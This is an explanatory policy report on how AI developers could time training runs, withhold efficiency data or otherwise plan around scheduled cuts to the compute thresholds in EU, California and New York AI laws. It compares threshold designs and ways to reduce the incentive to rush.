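# How AI developers could time and game scheduled changes to compute thresholds

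## Compute thresholds and three ways to lower them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which training an AI model is prohibited or triggers legal duties. A model or training run that exceeds the threshold is "covered" by the rule. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws with such a threshold. As training methods improve, developers need less computation each year to build a model of a given ability, so an unchanged threshold that once covered the most capable models begins to miss new models that are just as capable. Some researchers and campaign groups therefore want thresholds to fall over time.

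Developers can also plan around a falling threshold. A firm that knows the threshold will drop in January can finish its training run in December (rushing). If the size of the drop depends on known efficiency gains, the firm has a reason to keep its own gains quiet (withholding). It can also lobby over the measurements, divide one training effort into parts that each stay under the threshold (splitting), or class some of the computation as something the rule does not count (relabelling). How much a firm can do any of this depends on how the rule sets the next threshold.

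### Training compute and why laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. The speed of the hardware is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

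A developer can work out the total before it switches on a single chip. For large language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. The developer knows this at the planning stage, while it can still change the size of the model or the amount of data.

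The same figure can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The example model would therefore need about 190,000 chip-weeks, such as 19,000 chips for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely run at their peak. A cloud provider that knows how many chips a developer rented, and for how long, can use this method to check the developer's own figure. The check will be rough because there is no standard method of measurement and the laws differ on which computation after the main training run counts.

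The case for using training compute in law begins with "scaling laws", the finding that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails. Heim and Koessler add that training compute is easy to calculate, that outsiders can verify it, and that because it tracks cost, a high threshold leaves out small firms and universities. They do not think it measures risk well, but they want regulators to use it as an initial filter to choose which models to look at, and then to use tests of the model itself to decide what safeguards it needs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reaches much the same position and adds that any threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it.

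Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent, because a developer who trains with less compute ends up with a weaker model. This holds for a given architecture and training algorithm, but better algorithms let the developer use less compute without weakening the model. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this and describe it as a gradual advance in technique rather than active circumvention. That seems right for a fixed threshold. But when a threshold changes on known dates or in response to efficiency gains, a developer's choices about when to train and what to publish can determine whether a particular model is covered.

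### The thresholds in law and who can change them

The United States set the first compute threshold in government policy in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, and the thresholds that matter in late 2026 are those of the EU and two American states.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties also apply to a model below the threshold if the Commission judges its capabilities or impact equivalent and designates it as posing systemic risk.

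The Commission can change the threshold number itself by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that amends details of a law without reopening the whole. The EU AI Act allows this "when necessary" to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as grounds. It doesn't specify when the thresholds should change, by what formula, or in which direction. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

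California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's unofficial copy of the state's Senate Bill 53, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

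Only the California legislature can change the 10^26 threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider input from industry, among others, and how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible", in the words of AGORA's copy. This aim is sensible for firms trying to comply, but earlier determinations also help firms trying to plan around the threshold, and the statute has no provision for weighing one effect against the other.

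The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). To count as a large developer under the original version, a firm also had to have spent over $5 million in compute costs on one frontier model and over $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Because a fixed sum of money buys more computation each year, that spending threshold would have risen in FLOP terms without a vote. The amendment replaced it with the revenue threshold.

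A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will report every year from January 2028 and may recommend updates to the law. It can also make regulations, which Wiley Rein describes as a power to implement the act, for instance by adding reporting requirements. Such a power would not normally let the office change a number in the statute's definitions, so changing the threshold is probably up to the legislature.

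None of these three laws lowers its threshold automatically. They contain powers to amend the threshold or duties to recommend changes, but no schedule, index or formula. An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, came a little closer. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. It would have required a state agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a "covered model" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The bill fixed the dates of the updates but not the size or direction of the changes. Developers under the EU, California and New York laws have therefore never had to respond to a scheduled cut, meaning a reduction that takes effect on a known date, so predictions about their response must be based on their incentives and on how firms have responded to other kinds of rules.

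### Why a threshold might move down, or up

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. It comes from better model architectures, training procedures and use of data, and is usually expressed as a factor per year. A factor of 3 means that a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* takes roughly this figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and says that more recent data point to a much faster rate. MIRI is a research organisation that advocates a halt to the development of superintelligence. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months,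 a factor of about 2.5 a year. Estimates vary widely, but 3 a year is a reasonable working figure.

Effective compute combines the two quantities. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a base year:

effective compute = training compute × 3^(years since the base year)

A run of 10^26 FLOP in the base year has an effective compute of 10^26. Two years later, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has the same effective compute, because the effective compute of each FLOP triples every year and so grows ninefold in two. The two runs should yield models of about the same ability. If lawmakers leave a threshold at 10^26 FLOP for three years, a developer who then trains just below it is still not covered, even though the run's effective compute is about 2.7 × 10^27, or 27 times the original threshold.

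Heim and Koessler count effective compute among the better proxies for risk, but they reject it for now as a basis for legal thresholds because it is much harder to measure. A developer can add up operations from its own records, but measuring an algorithm's efficiency requires comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same score. Techniques applied after the main training run make measurement harder still. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost.

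Thresholds may also need to rise. Heim and Koessler argue that if experience shows that models just above a threshold pose little risk, regulators should raise it and concentrate on models that might pose more. Cheaper computation and better algorithms also let smaller organisations build models above any fixed threshold, and the duties are harder for them to meet than for a firm with billions in revenue. The regulator also has more models to supervise. Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in the following months. Such an increase is a reason to raise the threshold, although Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements as a ground for amendment, and those alone are a reason to lower it. Society may also become better at withstanding misuse, which would be another reason to raise thresholds.

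Much of this disagreement is about what the threshold is supposed to hold constant. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of capability must fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the few leading models of the day must rise as those models grow. Heim and Koessler put the growth in compute for the largest runs at about 4 times a year. Starting from 10^26, two years of growth at that rate would raise a frontier threshold to 1.6 × 10^27. If algorithmic progress lowered a capability threshold by a factor of 3 a year, it would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 over the same period, leaving the two thresholds a factor of 144 apart.

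California's law leans towards the second aim. The Department of Technology must recommend a definition that fits models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". In its findings, the legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind that frontier, but acknowledges that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor commissioned, recommended mechanisms for changing both the value of a threshold and the metric, and tied the choice to the policy's goal. It did not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. That uncertainty gives developers a reason to hesitate before spending money in anticipation of a cut, because a rise would make the effort pointless.

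### Three designs for a falling threshold

The designs that follow all take the first aim, a constant level of capability. They differ in where the next number comes from.

A **fixed schedule** is a threshold whose future values stand in the rule from the start:

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

T0 is the initial threshold, t is the number of years since the rule began, and h is the halving time in years. With T0 = 10^26 and h = 1, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 after one year and 2.5 × 10^25 after two. The formula describes a smooth curve, but an actual rule would follow it in steps, lowering the threshold on each cut date. The legislature sets both T0 and h when it passes the law, and the formula requires no further input.

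The schedule therefore relies on a guess about the future rate of progress. If progress is a factor of 3 a year, halving the threshold every year is too slow, and the effective compute of the largest run that escapes the rule grows by half each year. The threshold would have to halve about every 7.6 months to keep pace. If progress slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, halving the threshold every year would be too fast and would bring steadily weaker models under the rule.

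A **re-estimated index** replaces the bet with a measurement. At each review the regulator lowers the threshold by the algorithmic progress since the last one:

T(new) = T(old) / measured progress

If the regulator finds that progress over the year was a factor of 3, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP becomes 3.3 × 10^25. This works like an effective-compute threshold that the regulator converts into ordinary FLOP at every review, so between reviews a developer can still compare its own records with a plain number.

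| Years from start | Fixed schedule, halving yearly (FLOP) | Effective compute at that threshold | Re-estimated index, measured progress 3 a year (FLOP) | Effective compute at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
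| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The last column is flat only because the table assumes that progress is measured correctly. Whoever measures it, presumably the regulator or a panel of experts, needs to know how much compute went into a range of models and how well each performs, and developers hold much of that information. Errors also persist unless the regulator goes back and re-measures the earlier year. Suppose true progress is a factor of 3 in each of two years, but the first review finds only a factor of 2. The threshold falls to 5 × 10^25 when it should have fallen to 3.3 × 10^25. Even if the second review is perfectly accurate, it divides the wrong starting figure by 3 and leaves the threshold 50% too high.

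A **reproduction-cost threshold** does away with the running product. The regulator names a reference model, one whose level of ability it regards as the point where the rule should begin to apply, and sets the threshold from the least training compute that anyone currently needs to match it:

T = safety fraction × least compute that matches the reference model

Suppose the reference model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and two years later a laboratory shows that 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is enough to match it. A safety fraction of one half would then set the threshold at about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The fraction allows for the fact that the most efficient known method is unlikely to be the most efficient possible, and some developer may already have a better one in private. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a fraction of one half covers a private lead of about seven and a half months.

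The regulator chooses the reference model, the fraction and the test for what counts as a match. The remaining input, the least compute, comes from whoever carries out the reproduction, which could be a government laboratory, a university or one of the regulated firms. Each new estimate does not depend on earlier ones, so a better reproduction corrects any old mistake. But the threshold can also drop sharply at any time.

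If progress ran at a steady and known rate, three designs would give the same threshold on any review date: a schedule with a halving time of 7.6 months, an index with accurate reviews, and a reproduction-cost threshold with a fraction of 1 and a reference model trained at T0 in the base year. The designs give different thresholds when progress is uneven or hard to observe, and when someone stands to gain from a particular result.

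### The nearest real proposals

The closest existing texts are mostly proposals for international caps on training, and none of those described here sets future values in advance, as a fixed schedule does. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would prohibit systems above 10^24 FLOP (the "Moratorium Threshold") and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. The parties would meet to review the Moratorium Threshold one year after the treaty took effect and at least once a year after that. The draft explicitly recognises that algorithmic progress will reduce the computation needed to build dangerous systems. An international agency would be responsible for adjusting both thresholds, and could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely. This resembles a re-estimated index without a formula, because developers would know when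 the review falls but the size of any change would be open to negotiation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's own draft, also prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. A technical body proposes changes to these thresholds. If delay would pose a security risk, its director may change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, approves it. Each council member has a veto. A developer could therefore face a lower threshold without warning, then see it expire a month later.

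The MIRI draft also requires anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP to give inspectors access to the training code and data. Scher and colleagues expect this access to keep the technical body roughly up to date with algorithmic progress and help it adjust the thresholds. An index based on inspection data would depend much less on what developers choose to publish. The draft restricts research on better algorithms and limits monitored runs to a list of approved techniques, in an attempt to slow the progress that makes threshold cuts necessary.

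The starting threshold of 10^24 FLOP may not leave enough room for algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues describe it as a buffer because it lies below the compute of near-frontier 2025 models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 would match a 2025 run of 5 × 10^24 after about eighteen months, so the buffer against those two models could be gone before the agreement began. The research restrictions would not affect progress made before they applied. People could also keep using models trained before the agreement, which gives a developer who expects it a reason to train early.

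*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the scheme closest to a reproduction-cost threshold, which it calls a "Compute Pause Button". The paper first describes a low-tech method, in which an expert panel meets regularly to revise the limits, but notes that this leaves open how the panel would choose a number. It then proposes using a broad suite of capability tests. When a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous state of the art, the threshold can move.

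Al Ramiah and colleagues do not trust such tests to decide directly which models are dangerous, because a test can only check for dangers that someone has thought of. Calibrating a compute threshold is less demanding, since the tests only need to show that two models are about equally capable. They still want a substantial safety margin while the science of testing is immature, and this margin serves as the safety fraction in the formula. They name no reference model and leave the question of which tests would be suitable to further research. A working rule would have to settle both points, and the choices would matter a great deal to a developer with a model near the threshold.

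### What a developer can know and what it can influence

The formulas suggest two questions about any design. The first is what a developer can know in advance. Under a fixed schedule, it knows every future threshold from the day the law passes and can plan its training runs years ahead. Under an index, it knows the review date and may be able to estimate roughly the size of the cut, since it sees its own efficiency gains before the regulator does. Under a reproduction-cost threshold, the next cut may surprise everyone except the developer that has just found a cheaper method.

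The second question is what the developer can influence. Under a fixed schedule, it can try to shape T0 and h while the schedule is still a bill, but changing them later means going back to the legislature. An index gives it a new opportunity at every review, because measured progress depends partly on what the developer discloses and which measurement methods the regulator accepts. Under a reproduction-cost threshold, it can try to influence the choice of reference model and the test for a match, and it can decide whether to reveal the most efficient way to pass that test.

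## What a developer gains by training before a cut

Suppose a rule halves its compute threshold on 1 January, from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A training run that finishes on 31 December can use almost 10^26 FLOP and remain uncovered. A run that finishes two days later can use only half as much. Algorithms hardly change in two days, so the December run also has twice the effective compute and should produce a better model. In general, when a cut divides the threshold by s, the largest uncovered run on the day before has s times the effective compute of the largest one on the day after.

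A run due in early January is easy to bring forward. If it was due in June, the developer would have to train with December's algorithms and give up six months of progress. The earlier the developer moves the run, the more progress it gives up, and beyond some point it does better to keep the original date.

### How far forward a run can usefully move

The derivation here is original rather than taken from a published source. Let g be algorithmic progress per year and d the number of years by which the developer brings the run forward. Moving the run to the day before the cut multiplies the compute it may use by s, but divides the efficiency of its algorithms by g^d. Compared with the largest uncovered run on the original date, the rushed run therefore has this much effective compute:

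gain from rushing = s / g^d

The gain is greater than 1 only if

d < ln(s) / ln(g)

If the threshold is halved and progress is threefold a year, the limit is 0.693 / 1.099 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. A run moved three months earlier has 1.52 times the effective compute it could have had by waiting and staying below the lower threshold. The ratio falls to 1.15 at six months and 0.88 at nine months, so at nine months the developer would have done better to wait. For a threefold cut, the limit is twelve months.

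Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, also uses a central estimate of 3 a year, with a range of 2 to 6. Faster progress shortens the limit because old algorithms are then a greater handicap. The table gives the longest worthwhile move in months.

| Size of cut (s) | Progress of 2 a year | Progress of 3 a year | Progress of 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
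| 1.32 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 39.9 | 25.2 | 15.4 |

On the same figures, a developer that didn't train before the threshold was halved would have to wait 7.6 months. By then, algorithmic progress of 3x a year would have made up for the lost compute, and an uncovered run could be as good as the best uncovered run from the day before the cut.

These are upper limits, because the formula compares two runs that both fall outside the rules. A developer can often train at full size after the cut and accept the duties instead. If the duties are easy to meet, it has little reason to move a run by seven months, or at all.

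### Why the size of each step matters

If a regulator's cuts match progress of a factor of 3 a year, a single annual cut lowers the threshold threefold, and training the day before gives a developer a threefold advantage. Quarterly cuts reduce the advantage to a factor of 3^(1/4) = 1.32, and monthly cuts to 3^(1/12) = 1.10. The longest worthwhile shift in the training date also shrinks, since it always equals the interval between cuts.

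If the threshold fell continuously at the rate algorithms improve, training earlier would give no advantage. A run done d years earlier could use g^d times as much compute, but its algorithms would be g^d times less efficient. The two effects cancel, so the largest uncovered run would have the same effective compute on every date.

The cancellation depends on the threshold falling at the rate of actual progress. Suppose a continuous schedule lowers the threshold by a factor of 4 a year, while progress raises the effective compute from each unit of actual compute by only a factor of 2. Each year of delay then halves the effective compute of the largest uncovered run, so there is no limit on how far forward a developer can usefully move a run. A legislature that overestimates progress will therefore encourage rushing, even if it lowers the threshold in very small steps.

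If a threshold falls more slowly than algorithms improve, developers can get more effective compute from an uncovered run by waiting years, but each cut still creates a deadline. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and halves every January, while algorithmic progress triples the effective compute of a given amount of training compute each year. During the first year, the effective compute of the largest uncovered run rises from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. It drops to 1.5 × 10^26 at the January cut, then rises to 4.5 × 10^26 by the end of the second year. The best time in each year to finish an uncovered run is therefore late December. Developers would bring some runs forward from the following spring, and could delay others from the autumn to use better algorithms under the same threshold.

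If a threshold is due to rise rather than fall, a developer gains by finishing training later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a rule covering any model trained in the next three months whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest model's at the start of that period. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, the threshold rises by a factor of about 1.41 each quarter. A developer whose model would be slightly above the threshold in March could escape the rule by finishing in April.

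### What developers give up by starting early

Epoch AI's 2022 model of the "longest training run" deals with a similar choice. It assumes that a developer has a fixed budget, buys its chips at the start and must finish by a deadline. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to run, while starting later lets the developer buy better chips and use better algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r, the developer gets the most effective compute for its money from a run lasting 1/r years. With a longer run, it would gain more by starting a day later than it would lose in training time.

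In a later update, Epoch AI combined threefold annual algorithmic progress with a 1.35-fold annual improvement in the computation each dollar of hardware buys. This gives r = ln(3) + ln(1.35) = 1.40 and an optimal run of about 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the law counts runs by when they finish, the cut date is the deadline in this model, and a developer aiming for 31 December would start in mid-April. The threshold would give the developer a reason to start later and use more chips, since a run that has reached the maximum FLOP for staying uncovered can't benefit from more training time.

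A developer that moves a run forward by six months pays about 16% more for each FLOP, in addition to using older algorithms. The higher hardware price applies mainly to chips the developer has yet to buy.

Developers may not time their runs this carefully. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI researchers and Harvard students, tested the model on 95 past runs. The average run used a type of chip that was 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. The model predicts a trade-off between a longer run and better hardware, but the data showed none in most years or overall. The longest run lasted six months, within most of the model's upper limits, but the study concluded with over 95% confidence that the model did not describe how developers chose the length of their runs.

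This is good evidence that developers don't generally time training runs precisely, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to scheduled cuts. Members of the open research group EleutherAI told the study's author that they did not plan around better hardware and software because these were too hard to predict, but a cut date in a statute is easy to predict. The data also came from much smaller models. Even the study's separate check on large runs included everything above 10^20 FLOP, a level 100,000 times lower than the EU's threshold.

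The same correspondents said that developers sometimes adopt new methods or hardware during a run, and gave GPT-4 as an example of a run that changed hardware. A run that starts early can therefore adopt newer algorithms later, so the derivation overstates the loss from starting early. This matters most where a developer only has to begin training before the cut.

### Start, completion or release

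A law could apply the old threshold to runs that start before the cut, runs that finish before it, or models released before it. That choice determines whether the developer has to bring forward the start of training, the end of training or the release.

The start of training is the easiest trigger to meet before a cut. A developer could begin a run on a few chips on 31 December, add the rest in February and adopt better algorithms along the way. Epoch AI believes that developers can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort. Unless the law required a substantial start, a developer could gain almost the full factor s by doing very little before the cut. However, an honest developer would know exactly which threshold applied before it spent much money.

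With a completion trigger, the developer has to finish the whole computation before the cut, which it can do partly by using more chips for less time. At the peak rate of an Nvidia A100, 100,000 chips need a little over five weeks for 10^26 FLOP, and 200,000 need half as long. In practice both would take longer, and large runs do not divide perfectly across chips. Getting more chips can also take time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build up computing capacity. This delay applies mainly to expanding a laboratory's total stock of chips, so a large firm could reassign chips from other work, while a smaller firm might have no way to finish sooner.

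Under New York's original wording, whether a company counted as a large developer could depend on the meaning of "trained". According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the act when the governor signed it, a large developer had to have "trained at least one frontier model". A regulator would have to decide whether a half-finished run counts as a model the developer has trained. It would also need a test for when training ends, since developers often continue to train a model after its first release.

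The main drawback of a release trigger is that a developer trying to launch before the cut must finish all the earlier work sooner, including safety testing. A developer with a finished model and three weeks until the cut can most easily save time by testing less. A release trigger also leaves out models that a firm uses internally, unless the law treats internal use as release.

The EU's AI Act grandfathers models according to when they were released. Kumar and Manning noted that the Act might not apply to models placed on the market before its obligations took effect in August 2025. Article 111 gives the providers of those models until 2 August 2027 to comply. A two-year extension can be worth almost as much as a permanent exemption, because by the time it ends a competitor may need only a ninth of the compute to match the model, and the provider may already have withdrawn it.

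A reporting rule can also cover planned activity. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed such a rule in the Federal Register (2024) under the since-revoked Executive Order 14110. Developers would have reported every quarter on relevant activity in that quarter and anything planned for the next six months. If the threshold were falling, a December report would show which runs the developer intended to finish in the spring, and the March report would show which of those runs it had rescheduled. But the rule would need to specify whether the threshold for a planned run was the one in force on the reporting date or on the date of the run.

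### Duties, bans and the cost of complying

When a threshold marks the start of a ban, the developer cannot train the larger model by complying with extra requirements. The outer limit derived above then applies, because moving training earlier by any less than that gives the developer a better model than it could lawfully train on the original date. Bans can also lead firms to bring forward other work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes ways for the government to slow frontier development, discusses a temporary pause on improving frontier models and lists as one of the main pitfalls that companies might frontload data generation for later use.

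American state laws impose duties on developers. New York requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans, review them every year and publish a justification for any change within 30 days, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. One objection is that complying costs too little to affect when a developer trains a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

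The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, including internal and external evaluations, documentation and quality management. The estimate was 1.34% of total investment for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, 0.42% at 10^25 and 0.07% at 10^26. The Future Society favoured stricter rules and had an interest in a low estimate, but it used the most demanding draft available and San Francisco salaries, which both raised the estimate.

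If a developer rushes a run and uses extra compute to make up for the older algorithms, it needs g^d times as much compute as it would have on the original date. Provided the run stays under the old threshold, rushing saves money only if g^d − 1 is smaller than the cost of compliance divided by the cost of compute. The last column of the table applies this condition to The Future Society's figures, assuming algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year.

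| Size of run (FLOP) | Hardware and energy | Compliance | Longest move that saves money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €19 million | €0.8 million | 14 days |
| 10^25 | €193 million | €1.0 million | 1.7 days |
| 10^26 | €1,951 million | €1.4 million | 6 hours |

On these figures, the objection is right about large runs. A developer would not reorganise a €2 billion project to save €1.4 million. The exact limits are too strict, because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, which the developer can use again. If a run used up a tenth of the hardware's value, the limits would rise to about 16 days at 10^25 and just over two days at 10^26. An earlier release would also bring in revenue sooner and offset some of the cost of rushing, but neither adjustment brings the limits close to 7.6 months.

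Critics' estimates lead to a similar answer. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that complying with an earlier version of the New York bill would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Rinehart got these figures by asking language models to read the bill, so they deserve little weight. But even 2,810 hours at $395 an hour, the highest market rate in another of his articles, comes to $1.1 million. That is about 1% of the $100 million in compute spending the bill used to define its largest developers. Saving that amount would justify moving a run by less than four days.

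*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the source of that hourly rate, also reports an official estimate for the proposed BIS rule. The bureau expected the burden to total 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Industry groups called this far too low. If the true burden were ten times as high, it would cost each firm about $1.3 million a year at the same hourly rate, which is still tiny compared with the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

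These estimates mainly count staff time and outside evaluators, and leave out the cost of delay, which could be much larger. The Future Society assumed that the extra internal evaluation of a 10^25 model would take four months. If a developer had to finish it before release, algorithms would improve by a factor of 3^(1/3) = 1.44 in the meantime, and a competitor could match the model with about 30% less compute. Avoiding that delay would be worth far more than the evaluators' salaries. Liability, the disclosure of trade secrets and restrictions on release could also cost more than the staff time and evaluators. A firm that expects any of these has a stronger reason to train before the cut.

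The gain also depends heavily on whether the company is already covered. A company with one frontier model already needs a safety plan and people to maintain it, so another covered model adds relatively little work. A company about to train its first covered model has the most to gain from rushing, because finishing before the cut may let it avoid setting up a compliance programme, at least until its next run.

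The objection also weakens as the threshold falls. If progress is a factor of 3 a year, a threshold that keeps capability constant takes a little over four years to drop from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. Compliance at 10^24 already costs about 4% of The Future Society's figure for hardware and energy, and hardware will be cheaper by then. If hardware kept improving by a factor of 1.35 a year and compliance cost the same, the share would be about 15%, and a developer could save money by training up to about six weeks earlier. Duties that hardly matter to the first firms under the rule could therefore affect when later, smaller firms train.

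### Reducing the incentive to rush

Smaller, more frequent cuts are the simplest remedy. Developers lose little certainty if the schedule is fixed, because the law can list every monthly threshold years in advance. They do have less room for delay. With annual cuts, a run that finishes three months late may still face the same threshold. With monthly cuts that match threefold annual progress, the most compute a run can use without being covered falls by 24% over those three months.

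A re-estimated index is harder to divide into monthly steps, because the regulator has to measure progress each time. Annual progress factors of 2 and 6 correspond to monthly factors of only 1.06 and 1.16, and measurement error could easily hide the difference. The regulator could instead measure progress once a year and spread the resulting cut over the next twelve months. Developers would know each step in advance and, if progress continued at the measured rate, would gain almost nothing by rushing. But the threshold would always lag behind progress. If progress were threefold each year, the threshold would always be three times too high, unless the regulator started it at a third of the intended level.

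A second remedy is to apply the lower threshold to every run still in progress on the cut date. Developers would then gain nothing from a token start, but the rule can also catch those who planned in good faith. Epoch AI found that frontier training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and expected them to approach nine months around 2027, so a cut could easily fall mid-run. Under an index or a reproduction-cost threshold, the developer may have chosen its model's size before anyone knew the new threshold.

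The regulator could give such a developer certainty by guaranteeing the threshold in force when the developer registers the run. But this would restore part of the gain from starting early. If progress is a factor of 3 a year, each month of guaranteed threshold is worth about 10% more compute, and nine months is worth a factor of 2.3. A short guarantee, which expires if the run takes longer than planned, would limit that gain and still protect the developer from a cut in the final weeks.

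The third remedy is to end permanent grandfathering, so that models trained before the cut become subject to the rule after a transition period. Developers would then have to keep records and budget for duties on models that the rule didn't cover when they trained them. Some duties would also be hard to apply late. A developer can still write a safety plan for an old model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

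Applying the new threshold to every old model would also cover some models the rule was not meant to cover. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls to 3.3 × 10^25 after a year in which algorithms improved threefold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the first day has half the effective compute at which the rule should begin to apply. A model trained with the same FLOP on the last day before the cut has one and a half times that level. The new threshold would cover both models, while full grandfathering would exempt both. A regulator could separate them by drawing a smooth curve from the old threshold to the new one and comparing each model with the value on the day its training ended. This would remove the gain from rushing, but under an index developers would not know the exact curve until the review, after they had finished training.

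## How firms have acted before dated rule changes

No AI developer has yet faced a scheduled cut to a compute threshold, so the evidence on rushing has to come from other dated changes, including new EU duties for AI models, truck emission standards and a rise in income tax. The sign of rushing is a rise in activity before the date and a fall after it. If the rise and fall are about equal, firms brought forward activity they had already planned. A rise without a fall suggests extra activity, or demand that was growing anyway.

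### The EU's deadline of August 2025

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market got two more years to comply. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that these providers also need not retrain those models, or make them "unlearn" data, if this is impossible or if information about the training data is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. They must disclose and justify such cases.

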